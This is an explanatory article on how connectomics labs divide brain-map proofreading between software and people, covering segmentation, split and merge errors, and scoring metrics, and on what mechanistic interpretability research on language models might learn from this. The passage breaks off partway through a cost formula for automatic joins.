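# Dividing labor between human analysts and automated circuit discovery: lessons from connectomics

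## Brain maps and maps of a neural network's computation

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Such a map is called a connectome. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, gets from its input to its output. Its researchers map the parts inside a model and how those parts influence each other. In both fields, software now proposes most of the map, and the map has far more parts than people can inspect, so somebody has to decide which parts to check. Connectomics has worked this way for longer, and its labs have records of how much work the checking took and which errors it missed. Interpretability researchers can use those records to help decide how to divide work between people and software.

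A language model is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file knows every connection in the model and its exact strength, called a weight, but nobody knows what most of the connections are for. In connectomics, by contrast, researchers must first recover a brain's wiring from microscope images, and most of the field's labor goes into this step.

A complete map of a network's connections doesn't by itself explain how the network works. Biologists have had a connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, for about forty years, yet *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) still describes a synthesis of its genes, wiring and behavior as elusive. Interpretability researchers are in some ways in the same position, because they know every connection in a model but still lack most of the explanation. They have a large advantage over biologists, though, because they can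 run a model as often as they like, record everything inside it, and change any part to see what happens. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that no biological system allows this degree of access and control.

### Following a neuron through images

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other cells through branches called dendrites and sends its own signal along a highly branched fiber called an axon. The axon passes this signal to other cells at specialized contacts called synapses. One neuron can have synapses with thousands of other cells, some of them far away.

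Anatomists have been able to see whole neurons since 1873, when Camillo Golgi discovered a stain that colors individual cells at random and leaves their neighbors blank. A connectome has to include those neighbors, along with the finest wires and the synapses, which are too small for an ordinary light microscope to resolve. Most connectomics labs therefore use electron microscopes. Electrons have much shorter wavelengths than visible light, which improves resolution by a factor of ten thousand or more, according to Jain and Lichtman.

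Labs image the brain in very thin layers so that tissue above and below a wire doesn't blur the picture. Some cut the brain into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair and image each slice. Others image the top of a block of tissue, shave that layer off and image the next one. Both methods produce a long stack of pictures.

An axon that runs across the stack appears in each picture as a small closed outline among many similar ones. To follow the axon, a person or a program has to find its outline in one picture after another, through thousands of pictures, while the outline shrinks, changes shape, branches and touches its neighbors. Small error rates compound quickly. If a tracer matches the outline correctly 99.9 percent of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 pictures without a mistake is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 percent.

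Software first segments a brain image volume, dividing it into pieces that should each belong to one cell. Segmentation produces two main kinds of error. A split error breaks one neuron into two or more objects, and a merge error joins two different neurons into one object. Proofreading means finding and correcting these errors, whether people or software do it.

### Layers, activations and features

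A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms. The numbers the model computes while processing a text are called activations, and they differ from text to text. The model's weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed, determine how each layer computes new activations from the previous ones.

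Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own pattern of which earlier positions to draw on. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at a single position with artificial neurons, each of which multiplies its many inputs by weights and combines the results into one output number. An artificial neuron's connections are rows and columns in a table of weights, so there is no axon to trace as there is in a biological neuron.

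Early attempts to map such a network by labeling its neurons one by one ran into polysemanticity, which means that a single neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a particular mixture of neuron activity, called a direction, and the directions overlap. This can work as long as only a few concepts are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, the units worth mapping are features. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that researchers take to represent one concept.

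A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that looks for those directions. It learns a dictionary of M directions, d₁ to d_M, and rewrites the activations **x** as a sum of a few of them:

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁(**x**)·**d**₁ + f₂(**x**)·**d**₂ + … + f_M(**x**)·**d**_M, with nearly all of the fᵢ(**x**) equal to zero.

Each number fᵢ(**x**) is the strength of one feature on the given text, and **b** is a constant offset. Training penalizes two quantities together. In *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers Google's open Gemma 3 models, these are the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction, and the number of features in use. One dictionary from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders for the open Qwen models, has about 128,000 directions for a list of 2,048 activations, and around 100 of those directions are active at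 a time.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. To study that computation, researchers use a transcoder, which has the same structure but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. McDougall and colleagues explain that when researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection from one transcoder feature to another becomes linear, so they can calculate how much the first contributes to the second with far fewer confounding influences.

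These second networks are approximations, and sometimes poor ones. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

With features as the parts, researchers can look for circuits, which are sets of model components and the connections through which they produce a given behavior. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. On their map, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for state capitals to favor the word Austin. To test the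 map, the researchers suppressed the model's Texas features and switched on its California features, and the answer changed to Sacramento. They compare this kind of map to the wiring diagram of a brain.

Some researchers now doubt that finding the parts of a network's computation requires a second network. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each pass through the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units and estimates that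 roughly 90 percent of these units in another open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function. That estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what the auditor counts as one function.

The results are strong enough to reopen the question, though they don't all measure the same thing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron that contributes only one concept at a time could still have different functions on different occasions. One neuron in the paper promotes the name John both for a password-cracking program and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. An auditor who looks at the output would count this as one function, while an auditor who looks at the subject would count two.

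Researchers have not yet settled what the parts of a language model are, whereas the parts of a brain are mostly known. A nerve cell has a membrane around it, so two fragments in an image stack either belong to the same cell or don't, even when the images are too poor to show which. Lindsey and colleagues caution against taking the analogy between features and cells too far, because the concept of a feature is still fuzzy.

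### How large the maps are

The first worm connectome took a decade of manual work for its 302 neurons. By 2021, Jain and Lichtman write, researchers could finish eight worm connectomes in two years. Fruit flies came next, and a 2024 map of a female's brain covers about 140,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (2026). In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). Januszewski and Jain report in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that this map contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

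Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, some 420 times as many as the male fly map. Several groups have mapped parts of one, but a cubic millimeter of tissue, which already produces a very large dataset, is far less than 1 percent of the brain. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and cannot yet be mapped in full.

Feature dictionaries for language models have more features than a fly brain has neurons, but fewer than a mouse brain has. *Qwen-Scope* includes a dictionary of 128,000 features for each of its model's 48 layers, or about 6 million features in total. McDougall and colleagues use up to 1 million features per layer at four selected layers. The dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million features, and the one behind the Dallas example had 30 million across all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024.

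These counts are not directly comparable, because a fly's number of neurons is fixed, whereas researchers choose the size of a dictionary before they train it. *Qwen-Scope* offers two dictionaries for the same model, one four times as large as the other. A larger dictionary can split a broad concept into several narrower features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the outputs of attention layers, a dictionary of 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less reliably than one of 16,000, and suggests that this kind of splitting may be the cause. Mapping neurons instead would fix the count, but the map would still be large, since a large model can have more than a million neurons.

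### More map than anyone can check

The male fly map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor (MRC LMB, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026), even though AI did the first reconstruction. The result is a map that people have proofread throughout. Nothing similar exists for a large language model. If a reviewer spent one minute on each of the 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, just long enough to compare a label with a few examples of text, the review would take 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. That would not include the connections between features, which are the larger task because Lindsey and colleagues draw a separate graph of them for each prompt, and a model can receive any number of prompts.

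A lab in either field therefore has to choose what its people will verify. They can concentrate on the parts that a particular finding depends on and accept that errors remain elsewhere. They can also check an audit sample, a random selection of automatic decisions, to estimate the error rate of the whole map, but this leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

Two of the leading AI companies have moved away from the goal of a complete map. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its turn from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there long aimed to decompose models fully, and it now spends more of its time on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work is tracing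 why a model did something unwanted. Such an investigation needs a small part of the map to be right, but the investigators may not know beforehand which part.

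## How a brain map is made, and which steps people do

The teams that map fly brains can't know which neurons other scientists will want to study, so they proofread the whole nervous system. They work in stages and give priority to the pieces with the most connections.

The makers of the male fly map documented every step, so it is a good example to follow from start to finish. Most of the details come from *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the paper that *Cell* published in September 2026. According to Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025), Google Research segmented the images, while experts in Cambridge and at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, proofread the neurons and sorted them into types.

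| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | One preserved nervous system | Separate image stacks for 66 slabs of tissue | Microscopists, with seven electron microscopes |
| Alignment | The 66 image stacks | One continuous 3D volume | Software, with corrections by hand |
| Segmentation | The aligned volume | Small pieces, each meant to lie within one cell | Google's flood-filling networks |
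| Agglomeration | The pieces and a score for neighboring pairs | Larger objects, including large parts of neurons | Software, within limits that people help set |
| Synapse detection | The aligned volume | The sending and receiving sites of synapses | Two neural networks that learned from human labels |
| Proofreading | The objects and their synapses | Corrected neurons | 29 proofreaders |
| Cell typing | Corrected neurons and their connections | Named groups of equivalent neurons | Neuroanatomists, with clustering software |

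### From tissue to a rough map

The team examined 44 fly nervous systems in detail with X-rays and kept the one in the best condition. It was more than a millimeter long, too large to image in one block, so the team cut it into slabs 20 micrometers thick with a heated diamond knife. Seven microscopes imaged the slabs in parallel for 13 months. Between images, a beam of ions shaved off about 8 nanometers, so each slab took roughly 2,500 images. The resulting volume contained 160 trillion voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.

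Software then flattened the slabs and stitched them together, and people corrected the places where it had misidentified a slab's surface. The neck needed the most manual work. The team had sliced the brain and the nerve cord in different directions, so the two cut faces met at an angle of about 25 degrees. People marked the cut surface on the brain's side mostly by hand, and they inspected the join before making it permanent.

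Segmentation used to take at least two programs, one to mark the boundaries between cells and another to group the pixels inside them. Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and Li (2016), in *Flood-Filling Networks*, replaced both with a single neural network that produces one object at a time. The network starts at a point inside a cell and works outward to find the rest of that cell's voxels. At each step it takes in a small block of the image and its current estimate of the cell's shape, and returns an updated estimate. Where the estimate reaches the edge of the block, the block moves in that direction and the process repeats. Once the object stops growing, the network starts again from a new point.

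Many of the resulting pieces are only fragments of neurons. In the next step, agglomeration, software scores pairs of neighboring pieces by how likely they are to belong to the same cell and joins the pairs that score above a cutoff. A lower cutoff joins more pieces, which leaves people fewer split errors to fix but more merge errors. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (Nern et al., 2025) describes a reconstruction of the same fly's right optic lobe, which processes vision, in which the team deliberately accepted some merge errors. Proofreaders spend most of their effort rejoining split pieces, so letting the software join more of them saves work overall, provided people have efficient tools for undoing wrong joins.

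The team also ruled out some joins in advance. A neuron has only one nucleus, so they forbade any join between two nuclei. Early in the project, they marked individual fibers in the neck and the nerves, which prevented the software from merging any two of them. Nern and colleagues report that these limits considerably reduced the number of merged neurons, which take a long time to separate.

Two more neural networks detected synapses. One found the sites that send signals, and the other found the sites that receive them. In a fly, one sending site usually serves several receiving sites, and the networks detected 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites. To test the networks, people labeled every synapse in 114 small cubes of tissue spread over 81 regions. In the lamina, the outermost part of the optic lobe, the networks missed many synapses because some sending sites there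 have a shape that was rare in the training examples. The team trained another detector on the labeled lamina cubes, then labeled new cubes to test it.

### The proofreading protocols

Proofreading went through six protocols, and most of the team worked on the same one at the same time. The volume arrived in three parts (the right half of the brain, the left half and the nerve cord), so the team repeated the major protocols for each part.

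The proofreaders began by attaching loose cell bodies to their neurons. A fly neuron's cell body sits near the surface of the brain, and a thin fiber connects it to the rest of the cell. This fiber is hard to segment because it often runs alongside the main axon before joining it, so many neurons in the first draft had no cell body. A proofreader can follow the fiber more easily from the cell body to the axon than in the other direction. Attaching cell bodies early also exposes merge errors, since an object with two cell bodies must contain parts of two neurons.

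Proofreaders next split objects that contained more than one neuron, a step called cleaving. They inspected the 50,000 objects with the most synapses in the right optic lobe, then the top 50,000 in the rest of that half of the brain. They worked mainly with 3D views, because a merged object often has a shape that no single neuron would have. Scheffer and colleagues (2020) also had people look for odd shapes first when they mapped part of a female's brain for *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*. They considered this task still much easier for humans than for machines.

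Cleaving comes early because merge errors interfere with the later work. If an object contains two neurons, a proofreader who attaches a fragment to it may be adding synapses to the wrong one, and nobody can usefully compare the combined shape with other neurons. Proofreaders who noticed a missing piece during cleaving left a marker for later, so they didn't keep switching between splitting and joining.

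Once most of the merge errors were gone, the team could safely join the large pieces. In backbone tracing, proofreaders started with the pieces that had the most synapses and followed their main branches across obvious breaks. This gave each neuron a recognizable main shape, or backbone, and people could then attach smaller fragments to it.

Many pieces still belonged to no identified neuron. Connectomics researchers call these orphan fragments. When an orphan fragment touched a neuron that looked like a possible match, the team used focused merging, in which software shows a proofreader exactly where the two pieces touch, from several angles. The proofreader accepts or rejects the join with one click. The software chose the candidates from the agglomeration scores, so people were in effect reviewing joins that had scored too low to be made automatically.

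Other orphan fragments had no good candidate next to them. In orphan linking, a proofreader follows such a fragment through the images until it reaches a neuron's backbone. This takes longer than a yes-or-no decision, so it makes sense to do it after focused merging has dealt with the easier fragments. Nern and colleagues add that orphan linking would be unacceptably wasteful for a lab interested in only some of the neurons, because the lab can't tell beforehand which neuron a fragment belongs to. For a lab that wants to map the whole volume, orphan linking captures more synapses for the same effort than working outward from each neuron.

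The proofreaders tried to trace every fragment with 100 or more synaptic connections. In the central brain and the right optic lobe, they also examined fragments with at least 50. Even so, 5,329 fragments with 100 or more connections remain unattached because of flaws in the images or especially complex shapes. The proofreaders did not examine the smaller fragments, but AutoProof, a program trained on the decisions from focused merging, later attached some of them.

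In the last protocol, proofreaders searched whole neurons for errors that everyone had missed. They often viewed a neuron next to its counterparts, such as the matching cell on the other side of the brain. A missing branch is hard to notice when a neuron is viewed alone, but easy to notice when all its counterparts have that branch.

In several of these protocols, software reduces an open-ended search to a small decision. A person may have to follow a loose fragment a long way through the volume to find where it belongs, but can decide whether two touching pieces belong together by looking at one place. People still do the tasks that need more context, such as tracing a fiber through damaged images or recognizing that a neuron has an impossible shape. Software helps with these by choosing which objects people see first, usually the ones with the most synapses.

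### Cell typing as a further check

Neurons of the same type have similar shapes and connections, and most types appear on both sides of the brain and in other flies. Neuroanatomists sorted the male fly's neurons into 11,691 types, mainly by matching them to neurons in earlier maps.

They started with large, distinctive neurons that they could match by shape. Many other neurons look too much alike for this, so the team compared their connections. For each neuron, software made a list of how many synapses it shares with every type that already had a match, with inputs and outputs counted separately. It then compared two such lists, **u** and **v**, by their cosine similarity:

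similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and the denominator divides out the overall size of each list. A neuron with 20 and 10 synapses onto two types therefore gets a similarity of 1 with a neuron that has 10 and 5 synapses onto the same types. This matters because worse images or a worse synapse detector can leave one map with fewer synapses than another. Software grouped neurons with similar lists, people inspected the groups and adjusted the types, and the next round of comparisons used the new types.

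Cell typing also reveals reconstruction errors, because a neuron with large pieces missing doesn't fit well into any group. In the left optic lobe and the nerve cord, Berg and colleagues relied on cell typing to flag errors and mostly skipped the proofreaders' final review. Like that review, cell typing works by comparison, so it can miss an error that affects all the neurons of a type in the same way. The synapses that the detector missed in the lamina could have been such an error, and the team found them by labeling sample cubes.

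### How the proofreaders are organized

The male fly project employed 29 expert proofreaders over three years, almost all of whom had worked on earlier maps. New staff trained for at least six weeks, practicing on thousands of tasks in a separate database, before they worked on the real data. Everyone had refresher training when the team moved to a new protocol. Two senior proofreaders also reviewed other people's work.

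For most of the project the team assigned tasks at random, so several people worked on each neuron, and one person's mistakes did not pile up in one brain region or cell type. Random assignment also let the team compare proofreaders. In the optic lobe project, about 10 percent of each person's focused merging tasks also went to several colleagues, mixed in with their other tasks. The team measured how often each proofreader disagreed with the majority. The median rate was 0.8 percent where the majority had accepted a join and 0.4 percent where it had rejected one. Proofreaders who disagreed notably more often discussed their decisions and got more training. The proofreaders therefore judged these tasks consistently, but they could still have made some of the same mistakes.

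### FlyWire's open community

FlyWire, the project that mapped a female fly's brain, drew on a much larger group. It opened to all fruit fly researchers soon after it began in 2019. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues report in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) that hundreds of scientists and proofreaders from more than 50 labs joined. At first, labs mostly proofread the neurons they wanted to study. This gave them a good reason to do the work, but it didn't cover the whole brain, so professional teams run from Princeton and Cambridge later proofread most of the remaining neurons. FlyWire also recruited volunteers from the top 100 players of Eyewire, an online game in which people trace neurons.

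New users practiced in a sandbox, a complete copy of the data, and a coordinator tested them before letting them edit the real map. The professional proofreaders practiced on an average of more than 200 cells each, and their trainers compared the results with reconstructions known to be correct.

The professional teams began with every object in the central brain that contained a nucleus. They extended each one as far as they could and removed anything that belonged to another cell. They then worked through the remaining objects in order of synapse count, down to 100 synapses, the same threshold as in the male fly. Finally, they examined smaller objects that had 15 or more synapses with a single partner, because a threshold based only on total synapses would miss these strong connections. The teams concentrated on backbones, and people added the thin end branches, called twigs, only when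 they came across one or had a reason to look for it.

FlyWire needed a way for its many contributors to edit the same map at the same time. *CAVE* (Dorkenwald, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, 2025) describes the system it uses. CAVE stores the segmentation as a graph of supervoxels, which are small groups of neighboring voxels. A neuron is a set of supervoxels connected by links. To merge two objects, a user draws a line between them, and CAVE adds a link. To split an object, the user places a few points on each side of the error. CAVE then finds the weakest set of links it can remove to separate the two groups of points, which is called a minimum cut. Users see a preview of a neuron's shape in their browser and don't have to deal with the graph.

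CAVE also divides the volume into chunks and organizes them into a tree, with the whole neuron at the top and its supervoxels at the bottom. After an edit, the system updates the affected chunks and the levels above them instead of rebuilding the entire neuron. This keeps editing practical as maps grow. On a mouse dataset 67 times as large as FlyWire's, edits took only about 1.6 times as long. A typical merge there took about four seconds and a typical split about six.

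CAVE keeps a record of every edit, which matters because scientists were publishing studies based on parts of the FlyWire map while others were still correcting it. Researchers can retrieve the map as it stood at any earlier time and repeat an analysis exactly. The system attaches each synapse to a supervoxel, so if an edit moves the supervoxel to a different neuron, the synapse moves with it. The edit history also helps direct review. FlyWire's users could still edit a neuron after it was marked as complete, and if it changed substantially and nobody marked it as complete again, the project could flag it for another look.

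The FlyWire map had received just over 3 million edits by its second public release. According to the project's user guide (FlyWire, 2024), people with editing rights could still submit corrections, which would be included in later releases.

### NeuVue's queue of small tasks

Several groups using different tools can edit a single graph of this kind. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes how teams at five organizations proofread one central copy of a mouse dataset this way. The team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built its own platform, which breaks proofreading into small tasks and puts them in a queue (Xenes, Kitchell and colleagues, 2022, *NeuVue*).

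Each NeuVue task comes with instructions, a priority set by administrators, and a saved view of the relevant place in the images. No task depends on another, so proofreaders can work in parallel and do tasks in any order. When a proofreader finishes one task, the next loads automatically. Proofreaders can also skip a task or flag a problem.

The Johns Hopkins team used the queue to break up about 6,000 objects that each contained more than one nucleus, some as many as 20. Each object therefore contained at least one merge error. For some of them, an algorithm from Baylor College of Medicine suggested where to cut. The proofreader saw a preview of the cut and chose one of five answers: confirm it, confirm the location but ask for a better cut, reject it but report an error nearby, reject it outright, or say they were unsure.

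If the proofreader confirmed the suggested cut, software made it. If the suggestion was close but not quite right, an expert adjusted it. If the proofreader rejected it outright or was unsure, an expert followed the path between the two cell bodies and looked for the error. The first decision took novices and experts alike about one and a half minutes on average, while each follow-up task took six to seven. Novices could therefore make the simple choices while experts handled the difficult cases. Novices had to agree with known answers at least 90 percent of the time before they were allowed to edit the map.

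The algorithm had no suggestions for most of the objects, so people split these with a simpler method. Software drew a path between two cell bodies in an object, and a proofreader followed it to find the error and cut the object there. The process was repeated until each cell body was in its own object. This took about 10 minutes per neuron, compared with about 40 minutes for the method that used the algorithm's suggestions.

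Much of that difference arose because the team was still finding out how reliable its novices were, so it had five or six of them vote on each location. Even without the novices' hours, the route with the algorithm took about 18 minutes per neuron. Xenes and colleagues also attribute the difference to improvements in NeuVue, and to the simpler route letting a proofreader find and fix an error in a single task. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that teams can divide work too finely. When one person judges a cut and another repairs it, both have to spend time working out what they are looking at. The simpler route still used software to narrow the search to a single path, then left the whole repair to one person.

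How long people take to fix a merge error also affects how a team should set its agglomeration software. The team that built H01, a map of a cubic millimeter of human cortex, had its software join pieces cautiously, which kept cell bodies apart but left more axons broken. Xenes and colleagues suggest that with faster tools for fixing merge errors, future projects of that size could let the software join pieces more freely and so reconstruct more of the long axons before proofreading starts.

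## Split errors, merge errors and how they are measured

How freely software should join pieces depends on how split and merge errors each affect the wiring diagram and how long people need to repair them. Because both kinds of error can start at a spot only a few voxels wide, they barely change a score that counts correct voxels. Connectomics researchers therefore had to find other ways to measure segmentation quality.

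### Where the errors come from

Labs stain brain tissue with heavy metals, which make cell membranes look dark under an electron microscope. Segmentation software relies on those dark lines to tell cells apart. It makes a merge error when it misses a stretch of membrane and a split error when it detects a membrane that isn't there. *Large-Scale Automatic Reconstruction of Neuronal Processes from Electron Microscopy Images* (2013) describes both.

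Weak staining can leave a membrane too pale to detect, and tissue damage can tear it. A membrane that lies almost parallel to the image plane appears as a gray smear instead of a line. All of these make merge errors more likely. A crack or a speck of dirt can look like a membrane and cause a split error.

Missing slices cause mostly split errors. A thin axon may shift sideways across the gap by more than its own width, so its outlines in the pictures on either side do not overlap. Software that tries to bridge the gap may pick the wrong outline and create a merge error instead. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) tested one such program by removing slices and counting the right and wrong reconnections.

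These errors are most common in the thin parts of neurons. The Allen Institute's *Proofreading and Data Quality*, a guide to its mouse data, describes dendrites as mostly well segmented because they are thick. Axons have many more errors of both kinds, and the guide advises against using any axon's connections until somebody has proofread it. Plaza and Funke (2018) point out in *Analyzing Image Segmentation for Connectomics* that many synapses in flies sit on the thin tips of a neuron, so the parts that matter most for the wiring are among the hardest to segment. They add that a segmentation network works on a small fraction of a neuron at a time, so a decision that looks reasonable locally can produce an absurd shape overall.

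### What they do to the wiring diagram

A split error removes real connections from the diagram, and a merge error adds false ones. How many connections a split removes depends on where it falls. A split near the cell body can detach the whole axon and nearly all of the neuron's outputs. *Neural Reconstruction Integrity* proposes a score based on pairs of synapses that belong to the same neuron. If a neuron has 100 synapses, a split that puts 50 on each side separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, while a split that detaches a twig with a single synapse separates only 99.

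Merge errors also vary in how much harm they do. In the Allen Institute's data, most merge errors on dendrites involve stray pieces of axon. Axons have only output synapses, so the dendrite's list of inputs stays mostly correct. A merge between two axons does more harm. Sometimes several axons are joined where they touch, and a proofreader has to work out which pieces belong to the same axon, then cut and rejoin them.

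An axon can still be missing connections after every merge error has been removed. If the reconstructed axon stops short, its remaining connections are real but come only from the part near the cell body, so counting them may give a biased picture of the neuron's partners.

Synapse detection adds its own errors. The software can miss a synapse, report one that doesn't exist, confuse the sending side with the receiving side, or assign a real synapse to the wrong cells. Programs often assign a synapse to whichever objects overlap the detected site most, so a small shift in the site can select a neighbor. *SynAnno* (Lauenburg, Troidl and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which people look through detected synapses in a grid, classify the errors, and correct the outlines and the markers for the two sides. False detections are fairly easy to catch this way, but someone still has to search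 the images for missed synapses.

Proofreading the neurons does not fix these mistakes, because it changes which neuron a synapse is assigned to, not whether the synapse was detected. If a detector misses synapses at the same rate everywhere, all connections look weaker but keep their relative strengths. Misses concentrated in one region, like those in the male fly's lamina, make that region look poorly connected.

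### Scoring a reconstruction

To measure errors, researchers compare the software's output with ground truth, a reconstruction that people have made or checked with great care. For separate yes-or-no decisions, such as whether something is a synapse, they use precision and recall:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

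Suppose a volume contains 1,000 synapses and a detector reports 900, of which 810 are real. The detector's precision is 810/900, or 90 percent, and its recall is 810/1,000, or 81 percent. The same formulas work for proposed joins between fragments. *Bridging the Gap* uses recall for correct joins but divides the number of wrong joins by the number of neurons the software tried to reconnect. That rate can exceed 1 because the software may attach one neuron to several wrong fragments.

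Expected run length measures how far a person could follow a neuron before reaching an error. Researchers reduce each true neuron to a skeleton, a set of lines along the middle of its branches, and cut the skeleton wherever the segmentation splits it. If the correct stretches have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, and all the skeletons together have length L, then

expected run length = (ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + …) / L

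The squares arise because a randomly chosen point lands on stretch i with probability ℓᵢ/L, and that stretch has length ℓᵢ. Any stretch inside a merged object counts as zero. Google's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018) recommends the measure to biologists because they can compare it directly with the typical length of a neuron's branches.

Variation of information compares two ways of dividing the same voxels, the software's segmentation S and the ground truth G:

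VI(S, G) = H(S|G) + H(G|S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(S|G) is the uncertainty that remains about which software object a random voxel belongs to when its true neuron is known, and it rises with split errors. H(G|S) is the reverse, and it rises with merge errors. With P(s, g) as the share of voxels that lie in both object s and neuron g, and P(g) as the share in neuron g,

H(S|G) = −Σ P(s, g) log₂ [P(s, g) / P(g)]

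A perfect segmentation scores zero. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and cutting every neuron into equal halves gives exactly 1 bit.

### One wrong voxel

A hypothetical volume of 10 billion voxels contains six neurons. A and B each have 1,000 micrometers of skeleton and fill a quarter of the volume. C, D, E and F each have 500 micrometers of skeleton and fill an eighth. The neurons form five connections with a total of 150 synapses: C→A (40 synapses), A→D (30), E→B (50), B→F (20) and D→F (10).

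Now suppose the software labels one voxel of the membrane between A and B as the inside of a cell, which merges the two neurons into one object, X. Voxel accuracy falls from 100 to 99.99999999 percent. The connection list becomes C→X, X→D, E→X, X→F and D→F, and only the last is right. E now appears to reach D, although no real route connects them, and C appears to reach F through one neuron, although the real route passes through A and D.

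Plaza and Funke proposed a measure of connectivity for such cases. It pairs each true neuron with at most one software object and calculates the share of true synapses that connect the right pair of objects. They treat neither neuron in a merge as matched, so only the 10 synapses from D to F count. A more lenient scorer might match X to B, which would recover 80 of the 150.

| Segmentation | Expected run length | Variation of information | True synapses recovered |
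|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 750 μm | 0 bits | 150 of 150 |
| A and B merged through one voxel | 250 μm | 0.5 bits | 10 of 150 |
| A split in half, with inputs on one side and outputs on the other | 625 μm | 0.25 bits | 120 of 150 |
| A loses a 10 μm twig that holds all its outputs | 745 μm | 0.02 bits | 120 of 150 |

Expected run length and variation of information both detect the merge, but they hardly change when A loses its twig, even though this removes as many synapses as cutting A in half. Plaza and Funke saw a similar gap in real data when they compared an older and a newer segmentation of part of a fly's optic lobe. The newer one was better on every measure. Variation of information improved significantly, but it barely reflected how poor the older segmentation was for studying circuits. The older segmentation recovered 9 percent of the connections with ten or more synapses, and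 the newer one recovered 33 percent.

Expected run length can also overstate a merge error, because a large neuron scores zero even if the software has attached only a scrap of another cell to it. Sheridan, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation*, compared one of their own methods with flood-filling networks on a piece of songbird brain. The two had nearly the same variation of information (2.239 and 2.256), but their own method had an expected run length of 13.5 micrometers, compared with 16.7 for flood-filling networks, partly because it made more merge errors. Even a misplaced skeleton point can look like a merge, so *AxonEM Dataset* (2021) ignores apparent merges that involve fewer than about 50 skeleton points, or 2 micrometers. Scores from volumes of different sizes aren't comparable, since the edge of a small volume cuts the skeletons short.

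All these measures need ground truth, which is scarce. One of Plaza and Funke's test volumes took five years of human proofreading and is less than a thousandth of a fly's brain. They also looked for signs of error that need no ground truth. Many small orphan fragments in a region suggest split errors. An object with many synapses onto itself may be two connected neurons merged into one. In the optic lobe data, the object with the most such synapses was the fourth worst when they checked it against ground truth.

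### Why segmentation software over-splits

A proofreader usually fixes a split by selecting two pieces and joining them. To fix a merge, the proofreader must find the bad contact somewhere in a large object, then cut there without damaging either neuron. Cuts in the mouse dataset took an average of 43 minutes each, including training (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026, *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*). The simpler NeuVue route described earlier took about 10 minutes per neuron. For joins, *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a proofreader can handle about 200 orphan fragments a day, or 2.4 minutes each in an eight-hour day.

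These costs imply a cutoff for automatic joins. Let p be the probability that two pieces belong to the same neuron, c_M the cost of fixing a merge error and c_S the cost of fixing a split error. Joining the pieces has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_M, and leaving them apart has an expected cost of p·c_S. Joining is cheaper when

p > c_M / (c_M + c_S)

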